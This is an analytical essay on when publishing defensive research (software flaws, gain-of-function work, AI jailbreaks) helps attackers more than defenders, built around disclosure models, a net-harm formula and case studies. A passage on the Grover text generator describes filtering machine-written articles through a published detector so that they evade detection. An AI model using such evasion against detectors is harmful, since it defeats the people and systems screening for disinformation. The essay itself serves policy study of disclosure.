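# When published defensive research helps attackers

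## Why defensive research can help attackers

Defensive research is research whose stated purpose is to prevent, detect or reduce attacks or outbreaks. Examples include searching software for flaws, studying how a virus might become more dangerous, and testing whether an AI model's safeguards hold. Much of this work helps only if people outside the project learn the results, which means attackers can learn them too. Defenders often gain more from publication than attackers do, but when they do not, research meant to reduce harm adds to it.

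A flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites, shows how fast attackers can pick up a defensive finding. On 29 November 2025 a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, told Meta that a stranger could run commands on any server that used certain parts of React. A fix was ready by 1 December. According to the notice from React (2025), the team released it and announced the flaw publicly on 3 December, but held back the details until more users had installed the fix. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, also held back details to give people time. Attackers still began trying to break into unfixed servers within hours, according to *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Paganini (2025), in *AWS*, reported that Amazon's security staff saw several groups linked to China doing the same.

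Some of those early attempts probably failed, since Davidson warned on 4 December that much of the attack code circulating did not work. But somebody else published working code about thirty hours after the announcement, and Davidson released his own a few hours later. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records that on 5 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes the attacks on one server during those days. Intruders installed cryptocurrency-mining software on it on 5 December, and by the evening of 7 December several other groups had planted their own tools. The owner found out only when a visitor reported that somebody had replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, to fix the flaw.

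Davidson still had good reason to report the flaw. Without his report nobody would have written the fix, and an attacker might have found the flaw first and told no one. The announcement also prompted other researchers to examine the code. In a later post, React (2025) explained that researchers commonly respond to a serious flaw by searching the neighbouring code and testing whether the first fix holds, and that this turns up further flaws to repair. But the people who ran React servers were strangers to the React team and to one another, so only a public announcement could reach all of them, and attackers could read it too.

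The episode was not unusual. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flaw in Multiple Atlassian Products Exploited in the Wild*, the software company Atlassian announced a critical flaw on October 5, 2026, a security firm published an analysis of it on October 6, and another firm listed it as exploited on October 7. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Attackers Target Critical Atlassian Vulnerability Within Hours of PoC Publication* that the first attacks came within hours of the attack code's publication.

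### The basic terms

Computer security has the most settled vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets somebody do what the software should prevent. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is an exploit that a researcher writes to show that the flaw is real. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it. Researchers who practise full disclosure publish everything they know about a vulnerability at once, whether or not a patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes the aim as giving maintainers time to fix the software before the world learns what to attack. Davidson and React used coordinated disclosure, and attackers still had a head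 start on every operator who was slow to install the patch.

In biology, the dispute is over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Most of this research is uncontroversial, but some experiments make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or harder to treat. Supporters defend these experiments as a way to learn what to watch for in nature and what to prepare for.

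Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission or in good faith, to find its weaknesses. People who red-team AI models look for jailbreaks, among other things. A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give output its safeguards should block. When a paper describes a new jailbreak, the developer learns what to repair, but every other reader also learns that the safeguards fail, and often how.

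Such findings are dual use, meaning the same knowledge can be used to protect or to harm. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out that health officials can use information about potential pandemic pathogens to develop countermeasures, but people who want to use disease as a weapon can use it too. They doubt that anyone can list the biological facts that are useful only for harm and keep them secret. Knowing how a common medicine works could help a malicious reader, while an alarming result may protect people by prompting someone to act. So much of biology is dual use that the label alone is little help in judging a finding. It is more useful to ask how much the finding helps each side.

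The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the more precise term, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as the risk that true information, if it spreads or could spread, will do harm itself or help somebody else do harm. The word "true" excludes lies and mistakes, which do damage in other ways, while "could spread" includes findings that nobody has published yet but that might leak. The definition also covers cases in which knowledge hurts the person who has it, but the relevant cases for defensive research are those in which information enables an agent to cause harm, above all an agent who means to.

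Bostrom also classifies hazards by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out alone, and sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough. The React team and Davidson withheld the specifics, but the announcement and the patch revealed the idea, and somebody supplied the missing specifics in a little over a day.

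Defensive research can also create an attention hazard, even if it contains no new information. An adversary who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from and must search for a good one. Experts shorten that search when they focus on one danger. Bostrom argues that the more effectively defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more an adversary can learn from their conclusions. Lewis and colleagues write, for example, that American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own biological weapons programme.

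Bostrom does not treat this as an argument against defensive research. His paper catalogues harms and deliberately leaves aside how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He says in passing that one likes to believe that studying a risk tends, on balance, to reduce it. This is more a hope than a finding, and whether it is true may well vary by field.

### When the balance turns

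Economists call it a knowledge spillover when people outside a project use what the project reveals. Spillovers are mostly welcome, and they are a large part of why governments pay for research. Here the word mainly means attackers' use of defensive findings.

A project with a harmful spillover can still reduce harm overall. Let *B* be the expected harm that the research prevents by helping defenders, and *A* the expected harm that it adds by helping attackers, both compared with a world in which nobody did the work. The net reduction in harm is *B* − *A*. Sign reversal occurs when people expected the work to reduce harm, but *B* − *A* is negative.

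"Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills a million people counts as much as a thousand certain deaths. A finding may therefore have a negative balance even if no attacker has used it or ever will, which makes sign reversal hard to prove from past attacks. Nor is an attack that uses a finding enough to prove sign reversal. Attackers visibly used the React announcement, so *A* was above zero, but the attacks alone do not show whether it exceeded *B*.

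Both quantities depend on the release form, meaning what the researchers release, to whom and when. The same discovery might do good if they report it privately to a vendor, but do harm if they present it at a conference with working code.

### What rankings of defensive technology leave out

These distinctions matter in practice because a growing number of people are trying to speed up defensive technology. They are guided by differential technology development, the principle of advancing risk-reducing technologies ahead of risk-increasing ones. The principle assumes that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. For example, a world that gets good vaccines before cheap tools for making viruses is safer than one that gets them in the opposite order. A forum post, *Beyond Defensive Technology*, traces the principle to Bostrom and quotes a later paper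 that recommends delaying technologies that raise risk and giving preference to "defensive, safety, or substitute technologies". (A substitute does the job of a dangerous technology at lower risk.) The post also describes def/acc (defensive acceleration), a more recent variant set out by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. This variant puts more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing down offence.

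Anyone who wants to act on the principle with a limited budget has to choose between projects. A ranking framework is a procedure for scoring candidate technologies or projects by how much they favour defenders and ordering them for support. It is natural to score whether a project is meant to protect people and whether its direct product, such as a vaccine, filter or scanning tool, helps defenders more than attackers.

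A project can do well on both purpose and product and still teach attackers a great deal. Suppose a funder must choose between two projects, with invented numbers. The first improves air filtration in public buildings. It prevents 10 units of expected harm, and its publications teach attackers almost nothing. The second studies how a virus might escape existing vaccines, so that manufacturers can prepare better ones. It prevents 12 units, but its published results add 15 through misuse. Judged on purpose and product alone, the second project is better, by 12 to 10. Once the misuse is counted, it adds 3 units of harm overall, which is worse than funding nothing. Real projects do not come with such figures, and how to estimate them is a separate subject. But a framework that leaves out harm from misuse in effect estimates it at zero, which is often a poor estimate.

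*Beyond Defensive Technology* makes the related argument that defensive technologies are not good in themselves, because they protect whatever their owner wants to protect. It adds that anyone who publishes open science may find it very hard to keep other groups from building on it. The post is about people who use the science to defend a cause one rejects. Attackers who search the same paper for a way in are a separate problem, and a score based on good intentions fails to account for either group.

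### Misuse, accidents and products

The harm discussed here is the misuse of published knowledge, which happens when someone outside a research project learns something from it and uses that to attack. Arguments about dangerous research often confuse this harm with others that have different causes and need different remedies.

A modified virus that escapes from a laboratory can start an outbreak even if the researchers publish nothing about it, and the remedies are better containment or a decision not to make the virus. Lewis and colleagues similarly distinguish hazardous biological materials from hazardous biological information, and argue that security rules have developed around the materials while the greater concern has shifted to the information. Locking up samples does not stop anyone from using what a journal article describes. Critics of gain-of-function research usually object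 to both the risk of accidents and the risk of publication, so evidence about laboratory leaks tends to come up in disputes about publication, where it is irrelevant.

The third harm is misuse of the finished product. Encryption protects private messages but also conceals crimes, and criminals can use it without reading any research on cryptography. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of research that makes AI models resistant to jailbreaks. This research would also help a dictator who uses such models to watch his subjects, because they could no longer trick the models into failing to detect them. In the incident that JPCERT/CC described, attackers used both published knowledge and a finished product on the same server. They got in through the newly announced flaw, and one of the tools they then installed was an ordinary open-source program for connecting computers across firewalls,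 which they used as a backdoor.

AI makes the separation harder to keep. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Most of what it calls malicious use is misuse of a product, as when a person gets an AI system to help with fraud or a cyberattack. A published jailbreak comes one step earlier. It is knowledge that is useful to an attacker because it gets a product to help with requests it would otherwise refuse, so the harm it adds depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are bypassed.

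### Three cases

Software vulnerabilities are the oldest of the three cases compared here and have the most data. Researchers and vendors have argued for decades over whether, how soon and in how much detail to publish flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within days, though its customers may take far longer to install it.

The second case is gain-of-function research on pathogens, especially the 2011 experiments that made the bird flu virus H5N1 transmissible between mammals. Supporters of the experiments wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild strains. Critics feared that publication would give instructions to someone who wanted to start a pandemic, and people can't be protected against a new virus as quickly as software can be patched.

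The third kind of defensive research that can help attackers is published jailbreaks and red-teaming findings. These resemble software vulnerabilities, and many of the people who publish them come from computer security and follow its customs. But a developer may block a published jailbreak without removing the underlying weakness, and the fix doesn't reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

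The main reason to compare the three is the speed of repair. When defenders can fix a weakness soon after they hear of it, publication gives attackers little time to exploit it and defenders a lasting gain. Attackers have much longer if the fix takes years or does not exist. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) include the possibility of adequate defence among the factors that determine which side a publication helps. They also argue that AI researchers adopted their views on openness from computer security, where disclosure often favours defence, without showing that the same holds for AI.

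## What decides whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Sign reversal requires *B* to be positive and *B* − *A* to be negative. Research that never helped defenders doesn't qualify, because it had no benefit to reverse.

Whether defensive research helps attackers more than defenders also depends on what the research is compared with. A funder compares doing a project with not doing it, while a researcher who already has the result compares publishing it with withholding it. The answers can differ because a project may do good overall even if publishing its details undoes part of the gain. Shevlane and Dafoe consider the researcher's comparison.

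International relations scholars use the term "offence-defence balance" to describe whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge, asking how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers relative to defenders. A technology and a piece of knowledge about it can have opposite balances. Nuclear weapons overwhelm almost any defence, but knowing how radioactive fallout spreads helps people plan shelters. A door lock is a defensive technology, but an account of its weakness may help burglars more than owners.

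### Earlier models of disclosure

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, posted to a mailing list about software flaws, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asked how disclosure can both improve security and harm it. He started from two slogans. Computer security specialists say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system becomes safer when outsiders can inspect it, but Americans in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships".

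Swire rates each disclosure separately for how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It may help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and defenders by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his article, lists four cases. In the open-source case, disclosure helps defenders a good deal and attackers little. In the military case, it helps attackers and not defenders. For example, an army that publishes a map of its minefield learns nothing useful from the people who read it. Swire calls the case where disclosure helps both sides a lot "information sharing", and the case where it helps neither "the public domain".

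Swire also explains why soldiers and programmers came to opposite views about secrecy. A hidden defence works best the first time somebody attacks it. An army may get only one chance to storm a base, but a hacker can easily try a firewall, a mass-market program or an encryption method again and again, learning from each failure. Secrecy therefore protects such systems less over time. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a product has many outside users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command can make them install the defence. These conditions closely match the situation of the people who ran React servers.

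Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected on the same mailing list to Swire's claim that computer and physical security have no necessary differences. He said people know if somebody has stolen their chair but may not know if somebody has hacked them. He thought the paper so harmful to legal doctrine that he advised Swire to consider not publishing it. Whether defenders can detect an attack does matter, but some computer attacks are also easier to detect than others, so Aitel's point is a reason to add detection to the model rather than abandon it.

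A greater weakness is that Swire's model has no numbers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* praises the paper but calls the model only "semi-mathematical", because it rates effects as high or low. Those ratings are enough when disclosure helps one side a lot and the other a little. In disputes over dangerous research, disclosure usually helps both sides a lot, and two ratings of "high" don't show which side gains more.

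Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, tried to settle that case for governments that hold information terrorists could use. They distinguish general information, which lets readers work out weaknesses nobody has noticed, from target-specific information about weaknesses the government already knows.

In the model for general information, the government and the terrorists both search for weak points, and a release speeds up both searches. The terrorists eventually attack the best target they have found. Searching longer may bring them a better target, but it costs them money and gives the government time to repair the weak point they would have used. If the government searches much faster than the terrorists, they gain little from a long search, so they attack early and rarely hit anything valuable. If the terrorists search much faster, any release is a mistake. Between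 these extremes, releasing information is more beneficial the better the government is at using it relative to the terrorists. A release can therefore reduce expected losses even though it helps terrorists find targets.

Shapiro and Siegel give the example of the fingerprint system that the United States used to keep known terrorists from entering through legal channels. Two academics, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, analysed it using performance figures from a government website. They found that it was weak against people with poor-quality prints, and that scanning more of those people's fingers would improve it even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked. The programme's managers had never considered the problem, but were adopting a version of the remedy when Shapiro and Siegel wrote.

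Releasing information about a specific target makes terrorists more likely to know about it, but often makes an attack there less likely to succeed. Shapiro and Siegel would always release the information when terrorists probably know it already and the protective gain is large, and never when terrorists are unlikely to know it and the gain is small. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals within a few streets of the US Capitol, so a report about them reveals little. But if airport swabs routinely missed some class of explosives, an outsider would need to do substantial research to find out, and the government should keep the flaw secret.

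Publicity can also push an owner to act. Many American electricity substations depended on custom-made transformers that take months to replace, and the companies kept no spares because the parts rarely failed in normal use. Shapiro and Siegel write that the industry began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles had described the danger. Engineers already knew about the danger, but the articles put pressure on the industry to act. When a government has several targets to protect, however, strengthening one may send attackers to another that matters more.

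Governments can try to avoid the trade-off by telling only the right people. Shapiro and Siegel expect this to work better for a known weakness than for general information, because the government can go straight to the owner. With general information, officials would have to know in advance which outsiders could use it. The managers of the fingerprint programme, for example, did not know that they needed Wein and Baveja.

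Shapiro and Siegel's preference for openness assumes that a whole society can out-think a terrorist group. This is plausible for a small cell in hiding, but less so for a foreign intelligence service. Even a terrorist group may have an expert who needs only one more piece of information. They mention a chemist in the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo who reportedly worked out how to make a nerve agent only after he found the missing information in a chemistry magazine.

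*Protecting Sensitive Information* is more cautious. It complains that the open literature is full of risk assessments and imagined attacks that terrorists could use, and it asks authors to restrain themselves, without formal limits on speech. This fits much of what Shapiro and Siegel recommend, since they too would withhold a finding that terrorists probably lack and defenders can do little with. But an author who asks only whether terrorists could use a paper overlooks how much it could help defenders.

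Officials may have reasons of their own to consider only how a release could help attackers. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, of whom 67 per cent thought secrecy had increased since 2000. Sixty per cent said the changes in information control had made society no safer from terrorism, or less safe. Yet 53 per cent thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and somebody then attacked it, and 40 per cent gave that risk a lot of weight. Only 38 per cent of those invited took part, and the survey measured only opinions about safety. The answers still suggest why officials might withhold too much. The public can blame them for an attack that followed a release, but seldom for one that a release would have prevented.

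### The factors on each side

Shevlane and Dafoe drew on both papers to produce a longer list of factors for scientific research in general. The first factor on the attackers' side is counterfactual possession, which means that attackers would have the knowledge even if the research had not been published. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less publication helps them.

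Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count as a reason to publish. Suppose two laboratories each publish because the other is about to. Each can claim that its own paper made no difference, although together they gave attackers the result. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for setting a norm, but a forecast of one paper's effect still has to account for the other laboratory's likely publication.

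The next factor is absorption capacity, the ability to understand published knowledge and put it to use. Some would-be attackers do not read journals or cannot follow them. Much also depends on sufficiency, which is how much of what an attack requires is in the publication. Exploit code for a common program may be nearly all an attacker needs, while someone who reads a biology paper may still need a laboratory and years of practice. Another factor is transferability, which is how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, or the reverse. For instance, the design of a detection system can help an attacker avoid detection.

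Defenders may also already have the knowledge, or be unable to apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication can give defenders an insight to build on or simply warn them of a threat. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one an attacker will try, but redundant when a technology has a single, well-known misuse.

Defenders have to fix a weakness as well as understand it, so how much publication helps them depends on further factors that do not apply to attackers. One is how many more people or organisations will work on a solution because of the publication. Another is whether an effective solution exists. A superficial change may be enough, or the weakness may be fundamental to the system. Defenders may be able to detect the attack, but detection does not always stop or deter it, and some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm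 any defence.

Finally, the balance depends on how hard it is to distribute the fix. The owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once, but fixing a weakness in door locks may require a visit to every door. People update software fairly readily, but they are slow to replace hardware and even slower to change how they deal with one another.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect misuse of AI research to be hard to defend against because it so often exploits social habits. They cite a case of criminals using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Even a good detector of artificial speech might require surveillance of calls and a great deal of computing, and it would flag some ordinary conversations. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security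 on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They call their analysis preliminary, and it relies on arguments and examples rather than a count of cases.

### A simple formula

Shevlane and Dafoe give a list and no formula. The following one is not theirs, and it is cruder than their list, but it puts the main factors together:

N = L × [(1 − kD) × cD × e − (1 − kA) × cA × g]

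N is the net reduction in expected harm from publishing rather than not publishing, and L is the expected harm if nobody publishes. The letter k is the chance that a side would have had the knowledge anyway, and c is the chance that it can apply it, with subscript D for defenders and A for attackers. The share of the harm that defenders then remove is e, which depends on the resources for finding a solution, whether one exists and the cost of spreading it. The proportional increase in harm that attackers then cause is g, so a g of 0.5 adds half of L and a g of 5 adds five times L. Sufficiency and transferability affect both cA and g.

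Publication does more harm than good when N is below zero. L affects the size of the gain or loss but not its sign. Defenders can at most remove all the harm, so e cannot exceed 1, but g has no upper limit.

Here is an example for a software flaw, using invented numbers. Without publication, defenders have a 0.3 chance of knowing about the flaw. They have a 0.8 chance of being able to apply the knowledge, which would remove 0.9 of the harm, so publication lets them remove 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 of the expected harm. Attackers have a 0.6 chance of knowing without publication and a 0.5 chance of being able to use the flaw, which would increase the harm by half, so publication lets them add 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. N is therefore +0.404L, which means publishing removes about two-fifths of the expected harm.

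The numbers for a pathogen finding are also invented. Defenders again have a 0.3 chance of knowing it anyway, but only a 0.3 chance of being able to apply it, and applying it would remove only 0.2 of the harm. The defenders' term is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042. Attackers have only a 0.1 chance of knowing it anyway. Few could use it, so cA is 0.05, but a success would add five times the harm at stake. The attackers' term is 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.225, so N is 0.042L − 0.225L = −0.183L.

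The table gives the value at which each factor, changed alone, would reverse the sign.

| Factor | Software flaw | Sign changes when | Pathogen finding | Sign changes when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kD, defenders know anyway | 0.3 | above 0.86 | 0.3 | never |
| cD, defenders can apply it | 0.8 | below 0.16 | 0.3 | never |
| e, share of harm removed | 0.9 | below 0.18 | 0.2 | never |
| kA, attackers know anyway | 0.6 | never | 0.1 | above 0.83 |
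| cA, attackers can apply it | 0.5 | never | 0.05 | below 0.009 |
| g, increase in harm | 0.5 | above 2.5 | 5 | below 0.93 |

Failure to repair the software flaw is the most likely reason publication would lose its benefit. If the vendor has no patch, or hardly anyone installs it, e might fall to 0.1, which would make N equal to −0.044L. Attackers' prior knowledge matters less, because publication would still do more good than harm even if none of them had known of the flaw.

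For the pathogen finding, by contrast, no single improvement in defence changes the sign of N, because even a perfect remedy that defenders have a 0.3 chance of applying is worth only 0.21, against 0.225 on the attackers' side. Two improvements together can change it. If cD and e both rose to 0.6, N would be +0.027L. A change in one factor is enough on the attackers' side. If attackers had a 0.9 chance of knowing the finding without publication, publication would add little to their abilities, and N would be +0.017L.

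The value of cA is the most troubling number in the table. If one attacker in twenty can use the pathogen finding, publication does clear harm, but if fewer than one in a hundred can, it does slight good. It's hard to see how anyone could use past cases to tell which of these is true. People who agree about everything else may still disagree about publication because they guess differently about this very small probability.

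The formula can also mislead because it leaves out timing. It subtracts the attackers' effect from the defenders' as though the two were independent, but an installed patch protects against new attackers as well as old ones. If the repair comes first, the attackers' increase should apply only to the harm that remains. For the software flaw, defenders leave 0.496 of the harm and attackers raise that remainder by a tenth, to about 0.546, so publication removes 0.454L rather than 0.404L. By that method, g would have to exceed 5 before publication increased the harm. But when attackers strike before the repair, as many did with React, their increase applies to the full harm.

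The factors are also correlated. Releasing working code helps both attackers and defenders apply a finding, so it raises cA and cD together. Publication helps only the attackers who can use a finding but wouldn't have discovered it themselves, and those who can use it are often the ones who would have discovered it. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who already know the finding and can use it, and the other half are novices who neither know it nor could use it. Then kA and cA both average 0.5, so the formula implies that publication helps a quarter of attackers, when it actually helps none.

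Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately leave out benefits other than security, including economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian control over research. These benefits may justify publishing something that does net harm to security. A negative N is a strong reason to look for another way of releasing a finding, but it does not prove that secrecy is best for society.

### Locks, centrifuges and fake news

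In January 2003 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, publicized a weakness in the master-keyed locks used in offices, schools and apartment buildings. A person with any one key from a building could use it to make a copy of the master key, Schwartz (2003) reported in the *New York Times*. Blaze (2003) warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that this took little skill and left no evidence.

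Attackers could therefore apply the knowledge easily, while defenders had few good ways to respond. Blaze knew of no simple or completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but few buildings used them. This case resembles the software example with e reduced to 0.1. Publication then does net good only if kA is above about 0.78, so it matters how many attackers already knew.

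*Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) describes internet posts up to fifteen years old that explained how to make master keys. Blaze believed that students and burglars had long used similar methods. He first told locksmiths, the police and security specialists privately, then issued a public warning once he saw signs that the details were circulating in what he called the underground world.

Angry locksmiths wrote to Blaze that everyone already knew about the flaw and that it was too dangerous to publish. Both claims can be partly true, though Blaze dismissed them as contradictory. Professional burglars may have known about the flaw while most people with a key to an apartment or an office did not, and a story in a national newspaper reaches the second group as well. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that, for AI, one should consider all likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

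Blaze has the stronger argument on the defenders' side. He had heard that the lock industry had known of the weakness for over fifty years and had not warned customers, who might have bought better locks. Publication could not make the locks already in place cheap to repair, but it could change what people bought next. So the harm from publishing probably came earlier than the benefit, and how the two compare depends partly on how quickly building owners replace their locks. Blaze offers no count of break-ins that would settle the comparison.

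Uranium enrichment is a simpler case. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether anyone should have published nuclear engineering research on it in the 1960s, when countries such as India and Pakistan could have used it. Enrichment is a step towards a bomb, and a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Knowing the size of an explosion or the danger of fallout would help defenders, but they can learn both without knowing how to make a bomb. Defenders can therefore use the research to prevent almost none of the harm, and publication does net harm if even a few attackers lack the knowledge and could apply it.

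Shevlane and Dafoe add the qualification that a country with nuclear weapons may deter others from attacking it, so a government could describe its own enrichment research as defensive. Because that protection comes from threatening to attack in return, publishing the research would help defenders only by making more countries able to destroy one another's cities. The formula does not include deterrence, and anyone who believed it outweighed the added danger would have to argue for that separately.

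Grover, a text generator from the University of Washington, could help attackers write fake news and help defenders detect AI-written articles. Its makers released it in 2019, a few months after OpenAI had held back the full version of its own generator, GPT-2. They wanted to study AI-written fake news before propagandists made much use of it. The project page, *Grover (2019)*, reports the surprising result that the best way to detect such articles was to use a model that could also write them. Even with limited access to machine-written articles, Grover could tell them from human ones with over 92 per cent accuracy.

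Rowan Zellers, a member of the team, defended the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought Grover could not write well enough, or stay on message closely enough, to do much damage by itself. He argued that a serious adversary could build a bigger model, since the largest version of Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, and that defenders needed a strong generator to study and to turn into a detector. In the formula's terms, Zellers thought kA was high, g was low and e was high. The training cost supports a high kA for governments and well-funded groups, but not for a lone forger, who could download a finished model without being able to train one.

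The claim that e was high is less secure, because accuracy in a test does not translate directly into protection. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that a detector correctly classifies 92 per cent of each kind. It catches 92 of the machine-written articles but also flags 792 genuine ones. About nine out of ten of its warnings are false, so a website could not simply delete whatever the detector flagged.

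A published detector can also help the people it is meant to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the Grover team used the detector to filter the generator's articles, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of both could do the same. The detector improved again only after training on many of the new articles. A defender has to find those articles first, while a forger can produce as many as he likes. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as one reason not to make a detection system freely available, even though the system is purely defensive.

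## What attackers would have known anyway

Publication doesn't help an attacker who already has the knowledge. In two of the examples above, the master-keyed lock and the pathogen finding, defenders had no good remedy, so publishing did good only if most attackers already knew. People who publish weaknesses have long claimed that attackers already know about them.

### From locks to software

In London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two British locks that many people thought were unpickable. He opened one, made by Chubb, in under half an hour. Bramah had displayed the other in a shop window for decades and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it after about fifty hours of work over sixteen days.

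Some people objected that openly discussing the weaknesses of locks taught thieves their trade. Charles Tomlinson, who edited Hobbs's papers into a treatise on locks in 1853, called this a fallacy, because rogues already knew "much more than we can teach them". He compared such discussion to recent reports on how milkmen adulterated London milk, which had taught customers to be careful without teaching the milkmen anything.

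Thieves' incentives support Tomlinson's claim. Thieves profit from weak locks, so they have a reason to look for flaws, and they may tell other thieves what they find but will not tell the owner. Owners seldom examine their locks and rely on what the maker tells them. The fact that no honest person has heard of a weakness is therefore poor evidence that thieves haven't. If thieves do know, they learn nothing from publication and lose an advantage they were using in secret. In the formula, kA is then 1, the attackers' term is zero, and even a small benefit to defenders justifies publishing.

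Security researchers still argue this way. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, went further than most in May 2026 when he wrote that flaws found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". He was complaining about duplicate reports (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*).

Hobbs's opening of the Bramah lock supports the argument less well than Tomlinson thought. Hobbs was an expert with special tools and undisturbed access, and he still needed sixteen days, so burglars were probably not opening the lock already. He also had a commercial motive for showing that it could be picked, because he sold locks himself.

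### The attackers in the middle

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most, they argue, are in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, able to apply the knowledge but not able enough to have discovered it. Tomlinson, by contrast, wrote about rogues as though they all knew the same things.

The table uses invented numbers to show how many attackers could carry out an attack if nobody published it, if somebody published a paper about it, and if the paper came with working code.

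| Attackers | No publication | Paper | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 competent people | 6 | 60 | 90 |
| 1,000 novices | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Total | 14 | 79 | 600 |

Eight of the ten experts here could carry out the attack before anyone published, so the best attackers did already know. The paper still raises the number of capable attackers more than fivefold, almost entirely by enabling the people in the middle row. Releasing the code then enables the novices too.

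Total harm depends on how much damage each attacker does as well as on how many attackers there are. If each expert does a hundred times as much damage as anyone else, the paper adds only about a fifth to the total, although the code still roughly doubles it. The claim that attackers already know is therefore a better defence of publication where a few experts do most of the damage, as in espionage, than where many petty criminals do it.

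Which attackers benefit from a publication also depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. Almost no attacker would have found it alone, so publication helps even very able ones. In their "script kiddie" case, named after the hackers' term for people who run other people's programs, exploit code is so easy to use that even beginners can benefit. In a single AI publication, the main idea can help strong groups that had just missed it, the code can help people who could not have written it from the paper, and the trained model can help those who could not afford to train one.

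A government that runs disinformation campaigns may well employ people who can build a text generator. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this, but point out that people who can rebuild a model from a paper may still be unable to come up with the paper's ideas themselves. They also ask whether defenders would have made the discovery anyway. If the main defender against some misuse is a company with many AI researchers, such as Facebook, it is probably more likely than anyone else to make the discovery without help. Publication then adds little to the defence either, and a researcher who discounts the harm because attackers are clever should discount the benefit for the same reason.

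### How often two people find the same flaw

Attackers do not report what they find, so nobody can count the flaws they know about. Researchers have instead studied rediscovery, which happens when someone independently finds a flaw that somebody else has already found. If researchers rarely find the same flaws as one another, attackers have probably missed most of what any one researcher finds.

In 2005 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked when someone who has found a flaw should report it rather than keep quiet. He assumed that the vendor announces the flaw and releases a fix on the same day. Attackers then break into machines whose owners have not installed the fix, at a total cost of Cpub. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, it costs nothing. But if an attacker finds it, there is first a period of secret attacks, which cost Cpriv, and then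 the public attacks follow anyway once somebody notices. With a chance pr of rediscovery, reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost only if

pr × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

Reporting a flaw reduces the expected damage only if someone else is likely enough to rediscover it. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, the probability of rediscovery must be above 0.8. If they do equal damage, it must be above 0.5. These thresholds are high, even though Rescorla's assumption that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker makes reporting look better.

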